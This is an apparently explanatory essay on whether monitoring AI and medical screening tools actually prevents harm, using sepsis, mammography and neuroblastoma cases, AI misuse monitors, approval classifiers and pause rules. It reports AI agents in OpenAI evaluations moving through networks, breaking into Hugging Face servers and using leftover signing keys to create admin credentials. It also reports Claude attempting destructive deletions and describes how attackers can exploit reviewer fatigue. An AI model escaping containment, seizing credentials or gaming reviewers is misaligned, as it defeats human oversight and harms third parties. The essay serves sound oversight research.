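Hospitals have relied on AI tools with less checking than one might expect. The best-known case is a model from Epic, which makes electronic health record software. The model estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it by 2021. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

That year, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation based on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 843 cases, so the alerts would often have been for patients they were already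 treating.

The researchers could count the 1,709 missed cases because they applied the same definition of sepsis to every stay, whether or not the model had raised an alert. If they had looked only at patients with alerts, they would have found none of these cases. Differences in the definition of sepsis or the mix of patients may partly explain the gap from Epic's figures, but the gap would still have affected a hospital relying on the model. A hospital usually finds out which of its patients became seriously ill, but AI developers seldom have such complete records and may never learn what a customer did with an answer.

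Regulators have not made such checks routine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The agency's own guidelines emphasise continued evaluation. Dolin and colleagues describe current practice as sporadic and largely manual, and warn that patients may be seriously harmed before clinicians notice that a tool has got worse. Average figures can also hide a decline in a tool's performance for one group of patients.

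Dolin and colleagues propose two kinds of statistical test. The first detects changes in the data since the developer validated the tool. The inputs may be different, as when a chatbot gains many users in a new profession. The condition may have become more or less common, as in a wave of fraud. The correct answer for the same input may also have changed, as when a developer bans something it used to allow. The second test detects whether accuracy has fallen by more than an amount fixed in advance. Data can change without making a tool less accurate, so they would run the second test when the first finds a change.

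A developer can run some versions of the first test on unlabelled traffic, but the second needs correct labels, and Dolin and colleagues consider the shortage of labels a major unsolved problem. The shortage is worse for monitors of rare misuse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs about 150 harmful exchanges from before the change and 150 from after it, all found without relying on the monitor. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, it takes about 1.5 million exchanges to yield each 150. A large developer may have that much traffic in a day, but reviewers could not read it all, so in practice the developer would have to use another monitor's scores to choose what they read.

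## Trials of whether monitoring reduces harm

Even if a developer could track a monitor's accuracy continuously, that would not show whether the monitor prevents harm. An alert helps only if a person or an automatic system responds in time and the response works.

On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that staff traced the activity to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop it. An accuracy study would still have counted the alert as a success. In July, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early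 signals could have triggered an earlier response, though nobody can be sure that stopping the June evaluation would have prevented the break-in.

Several things have to go right between an alert and a better outcome.

| Link | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The monitor flags the harmful activity | It misses the activity, or flags it after the damage is done |
| Review | Somebody examines the alert in time | Alerts arrive faster than people can read them |
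| Decision | The reviewer recognises the danger | The reviewer takes a true alert for a false one, or thinks it unimportant |
| Action | The response takes effect | The agent has already copied a password, or the user has a second account |
| Outcome | The response prevents the harm | The user gets the same help elsewhere |

The losses multiply. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful activity, people examine 80% of those alerts in time, they recognise the danger in 70% of the ones they examine, their response takes effect 90% of the time, and half of the effective responses prevent the harm. The share of harm prevented is then

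$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 23\%$$

Perfect sensitivity would raise this to only 25%, whereas making every effective response prevent the harm would raise it to 45%. These numbers are invented for illustration. A developer that measures only sensitivity can't know which improvement would prevent the most harm.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to look at again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first product in 1998, but few radiologists adopted it at first. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes its later spread to a decision by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. Radiologists came to use it for most US screening mammograms before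 anyone had shown that it improved women's health.

Some evidence suggested that CAD could help. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. In 31 of the cases, an earlier reading had found nothing wrong, but the woman had developed cancer before her next screening. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but the share of healthy women they wanted to recall also rose, from 17% to 24%.

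The software had marked the cancer in 16 of the 31 cases, or 52%. The radiologists would have found at least that share of the cancers if they had acted on every correct mark, so they must have dismissed some. They had good reason to be sceptical, because the software also marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. Ordinary screening finds cancer in about five women in 1,000. At the same rate of false marks, only about one marked mammogram in 160 would show cancer, even if the software marked every cancer.

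In 2015, Lehman and colleagues published a much larger study, covering 271 radiologists and 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85% with CAD and 87% without it, and radiologists found about four cancers per 1,000 screenings either way. The women weren't randomly assigned, so some difference between the groups might have hidden a small benefit. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes other studies with results ranging from no increase in cancers found to an increase of 20%. The software was already in general use by the time researchers had data on this scale.

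### Screening infants for neuroblastoma

Doctors did respond to positive screening results for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, but their response didn't help. Most of these tumours release chemicals that a urine test can detect before a child has symptoms. Doctors cure about 90% of children whose cancer appears before 18 months of age, so early detection seemed certain to save lives. Japan extended screening nationwide in 1984 and, according to *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*, tested 87% of its infants in 1997.

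Survival seemed to improve in the screened children, but as Woods (2021) explains in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, survival rates can be misleading because some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment. If five of ten children with dangerous tumours die, survival is 50%. If screening also finds ten children with harmless tumours, survival rises to 75%, although the same five children die. Researchers therefore had to count deaths in the whole population, and two projects did so with proper comparison groups.

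| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Screening period | 1989 to 1994 | 1994 to 1999 |
| Age at screening | 3 weeks and 6 months | 1 year |
| Children in the screened group | About 500,000 | 2.6 million |
| Comparison group | Areas without screening, with 2.4 million births | The ten states that did not offer screening |
| Take-up | 91% at 3 weeks, 74% at 6 months | 61% |
| Cases found | 118, when 54.5 were expected | About twice the usual number |
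| Deaths per 100,000, screened group | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Deaths per 100,000, comparison groups | 3.3 to 5.3 | 3.8 |

Screening children for neuroblastoma doubled the number of diagnoses without reducing advanced disease or measurably reducing deaths. The German figures imply only about 90 deaths in the screened group, and a count that small can vary by 20% either way by chance, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. But doctors were treating many children who would have recovered without treatment. Japan stopped its programme in 2003 because of this overdiagnosis and the lack of evidence that screening saved lives, as *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality* recounts.

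Woods explains that the test mostly found tumours that would have disappeared or been easy to cure. The deadly ones didn't release enough of the chemicals, grew too fast between screenings, or resisted treatment even when small. A misuse monitor could fail in the same way if it mainly stopped people too clumsy to do any harm, while capable ones got past it. The developer would block a large and growing number of requests, all correctly labelled as harmful, without reducing the number of attacks.

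### The MASAI trial

More recent mammography software has had a much better test, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

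*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the trial's first results, which covered 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In a later analysis of the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%.

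Neuroblastoma screening showed that finding more cancers isn't enough, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. If AI mostly added harmless tumours to the total, the number of interval cancers would stay the same. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that, in the latest results, screening with AI led to 12% fewer interval cancers and had a sensitivity 6.7 percentage points higher, at the same specificity of 98.5%. The fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI did no worse, and AI passed that test. Nobody yet knows whether screening with AI will reduce the number of women who die.

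The trial compared two complete ways of working, including how radiologists used the software's scores. It also shows that a test can be useful if it achieves the same outcome with much less work.

Trials are slow, and the software they test may change before they finish. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on existing mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but it did not give the top score to more of the interval cancers. A retrospective check like this can help show whether an old trial result still applies, and developers of monitors would need such checks more often.

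### Net benefit

A trial may find that monitoring prevents some harm and also disrupts a lot of harmless work. *Net benefit* puts both on one scale:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false ones, $n$ the number of exchanges, and $p$ the lowest probability of harm at which one would act. The choice of $p$ implies how bad a false alarm is. If acting on a true alert brings a benefit $B$ and acting on a false one causes a loss $C$, the expected benefit and loss are equal at probability $p$, so $pB = (1-p)C$. The ratio of the loss to the benefit, $C/B$, is therefore $p/(1-p)$.

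Take the earlier monitor, which raises 90 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones per million exchanges. For a developer willing to act at a 0.1% probability of harm, the net benefit per million exchanges is

$$90 - 5{,}000 \times \frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 85$$

This is as good as catching 85 harmful exchanges with no false alarms. For a developer who would act only at 5%, it is

$$90 - 5{,}000 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx -173$$

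and the developer would do better to ignore the alerts. The change from positive to negative comes at 1.8%, which is the monitor's positive predictive value.

The right $p$ depends on the action an alert triggers. A 0.1% chance of serious harm may justify having someone read a conversation, while closing an account should require a chance far above 5%. Alerts that are useful for choosing which conversations to read can therefore do more harm than good if they are used to close accounts.

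The formula counts every true alert as a full success. If $p$ was chosen on the assumption that acting on a true alert always prevents the harm, but it does so in only one case in 20, the 90 true alerts count as only 4.5. The net benefit is then slightly negative even at 0.1%. True alerts on requests the model would have refused anyway should count as zero.

False alarms also vary in how much harm they do. Interrupting a casual question does little harm, but blocking legitimate biology research or security work can leave people less safe. When OpenAI limited the hacking abilities of its Astra model, it acknowledged that this would also stop some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

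### OpenAI's pause rule

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI changed how its staff must respond to monitoring alerts. Under the new rules, set out in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

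Under the new rule, staff pause the training run when they are unsure whether an alert is real. This addresses the step that failed in June, and in terms of net benefit it amounts to choosing a very low $p$ for the most serious alerts. The rule could still fail if pressure to keep an expensive run going made staff too ready to call an alert false.

The timing may matter more. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to respond. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour even if everyone met these time limits, which is about as long as the long-running model described earlier needed to find a weakness in its sandbox.

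The rules cover all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, they cover every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. An activation probe alone uses a tiny fraction of that, so most of the added compute presumably goes to the AI investigators that examine what the probes flag.

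OpenAI has not published how many alerts, pauses or false alarms have occurred under the new rules, so outsiders can't judge how well they work. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the hacking tests to measure what the models could really do. Based on retrospective tests, it says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. This is plausible, but in a heading in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says only that these safeguards "would have detected" it.

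### How well people handle alerts

The best evidence on human review comes from an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, the agent used to ask its user to approve commands one at a time. In the new "auto mode", a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and at some point replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. The classifier then checked the same commands.

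| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding human approval as a second check would have raised the classifier's rate only to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

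The testers also had less at stake than real developers, since nothing they approved could damage their own work. But real users don't seem much more careful. They approve 97% of such requests, though most are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that people do pay attention when a decision seems to need it. The experiment measured only sensitivity, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

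Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. Part of the drop may also reflect who was still being tested by then, because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

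Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to explore what fatigue would mean for a monitor that refers risky actions to a person. The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of $C$ reviews, then gets worse by two percentage points with each further one until reliability reaches 20%:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the monitor referred everything, and 42% when it referred the riskiest 64%. An attacker could also exploit the fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. If the monitor referred 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to give the attack a 40% chance.

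The simulation can't confirm that too much review can be harmful, because that result follows directly from its assumption that reviewers tire. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study of real reviewers. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is optimistic given that Anthropic's testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even at the start.

Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and believe false alarms. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people checking AI-generated advertisements accepted 75% of an AI judge's findings about product errors. Reviewers labeled a second set of advertisements without seeing the judge's findings, and according to their labels, only 46% of those findings were correct. The reviewers who saw the findings may have deferred to the judge, but the first set of advertisements probably also contained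 more errors, which would make more of the findings correct.

Trained security staff should do better than people who click through requests while trying to finish something else, but little seems to be known about how much better. LLMBase, an AI website, reports that about 1,000 conversations monitored inside OpenAI raised alerts serious enough for human review, many of them from red-teaming. It does not report how often the reviewers were right.

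### Harm in real use

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison comes closer to measuring prevented harm than any accuracy study does, but it has two serious weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have differed from the others in experience or in the work they did. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because those sessions contained blocked commands, the percentage of flagged sessions with harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

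Individual cases offer a different kind of persuasive evidence. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from ending processes on about two thousand groups of containers and from deleting training in progress on hundreds of processors. It is hard to see what else would have prevented this. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That figure is more like the count of neuroblastomas, because it doesn't show how many of the blocked actions would have done damage.

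Whether monitoring reduces harm also depends on what happens after a block. According to Anthropic, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval of each action. An agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions therefore ends up under the kind of review that caught 13.6% of such actions.

Much less is known about what people do after a monitor blocks their harmful requests. Participants in red-team trials kept trying, but developers were paying them to. An ordinary user might give up, rephrase the request, open another account, or switch to a model without a monitor. Only giving up clearly counts as harm prevented, and a developer can't easily see when someone has switched to another model.

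The experiment with testers was controlled, but its dangerous commands could never run, so it could not measure actual harm. The comparison of real sessions did measure harm, but without random assignment. There may be no published controlled experiment that measures a monitor's effect on actual harm.

### Designs that could come closer

The most direct design is to monitor a random selection of accounts, leave the rest unmonitored, and count the harmful events in each group. If monitoring halves the rate of harm, a trial with equal groups would need about 47 harmful events in the unmonitored group and 24 in the monitored group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. If one in a million unmonitored conversations leads to a harmful event, each group would need 47 million conversations. A large developer has that much traffic, but it would have to leave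 half of these conversations unprotected, and it would need a way to learn about harm that it mostly cannot observe.

*Randomised thresholds* avoid much of the ethical problem. The developer keeps the existing threshold for most accounts and picks others at random for a lower, stricter one, so nobody loses any protection. Judges who don't know which group an account was in then assess how often people in each group obtain harmful help over the following weeks. The developer randomises accounts rather than conversations because a person who is refused once can try again. Harmless users in the stricter group would be interrupted more often. The result would apply only to borderline requests and to help obtained from that developer's model.

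A developer that already plans to launch a monitor could use *staggered introduction*, turning it on for groups of customers in a random order until all of them have it. Customers still waiting serve as the comparison group. But attackers may move to customers who don't have the monitor yet, which would make the monitor look more effective than it is. A new model or a widely shared jailbreak halfway through could also change the rate of harm in every group. The Quebec researchers compared whole regions partly because they expected a randomised trial within the province to mix up who had been screened.

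*Planted test cases* test the steps between an alert and the response. A developer adds realistic incidents to its reviewers' queue without saying which ones they are, then records how many lead to the right action and how fast. With about 100 cases, it could estimate a response rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points. Staff should know that planted cases exist, and the developer should have a plan for the disruption before anyone takes a real system offline because of one. Planting many cases could also distort the result, because reviewers may become more alert than normal when more of the alerts deserve action. In a queue of 5,090 alerts of which 90 are true, planting another 90 nearly doubles the share that deserve action.

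Developers could also copy the MASAI trial and randomly assign each alert to one of two review procedures. For example, one person could read every alert in the first procedure, while in the second an AI model reads them first and passes on the doubtful cases. Every alert would still be reviewed, so the ethical objection is weak. To find out which procedure missed more, someone who does not know the first decision would have to re-examine a sample of the dismissed alerts.

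### Harms too rare for a trial

None of these designs could measure a monitor's effect on AI-assisted biological attacks. Such an attack may never happen, and nobody would accept a trial with 47 of them in its control group. Developers can therefore argue that for the worst harms, accuracy studies and red-team trials have to be enough, and that waiting for better evidence would be dangerous.

They are right about the final outcome. A trial of neuroblastoma screening was already barely feasible. Estève, Parker and colleagues (1995), in *Is neuroblastoma screening evaluation needed and feasible?*, calculated that testing a later screening age would require half a million children a year for five to seven years, and as many again for comparison. Medicine also often accepts tests without a trial of their effect on health, relying instead on a chain of evidence like the one the EGAPP working group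 uses.

A test that finds a disease may not help the patient, so the benefit needs its own evidence. For the BRCA tests, studies of preventive surgery provide that evidence. The people a new test finds also have to resemble those in the treatment studies. Neuroblastoma screening failed this requirement because most of the children it found would have survived without screening.

For misuse by people, the equivalent of a treatment effect is the share of dangerous users whom a refusal or a closed account actually stops. Nobody has a good estimate of this share. If a monitor catches 90% of attempts, staff act correctly on 15% to 90% of the alerts, and the action stops 10% to 90% of those users, then the monitor prevents between 1% and 73% of the harm. Further study of the detection rate would hardly narrow that range. Red-team trials can help in part by measuring how hard it is to get help from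 one model after a refusal, but they don't measure how many people would get it from another.

The link between monitoring and reduced harm is stronger when the danger comes from an AI agent inside the developer's own systems. Halting its output stops the agent, which can't take its request to a competitor. Even so, Sabin reports that on 19 July one of OpenAI's models found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create an administrator's credential. Stopping the earlier agents after they had left the keys would not have prevented this.

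Developers can also test how staff respond to a monitor's alerts, even though real incidents are rare. Just as hospitals rehearse for disasters, a developer can stage a break-in by an AI agent in an isolated copy of its systems at three in the morning and time how long staff take to pause the agent.
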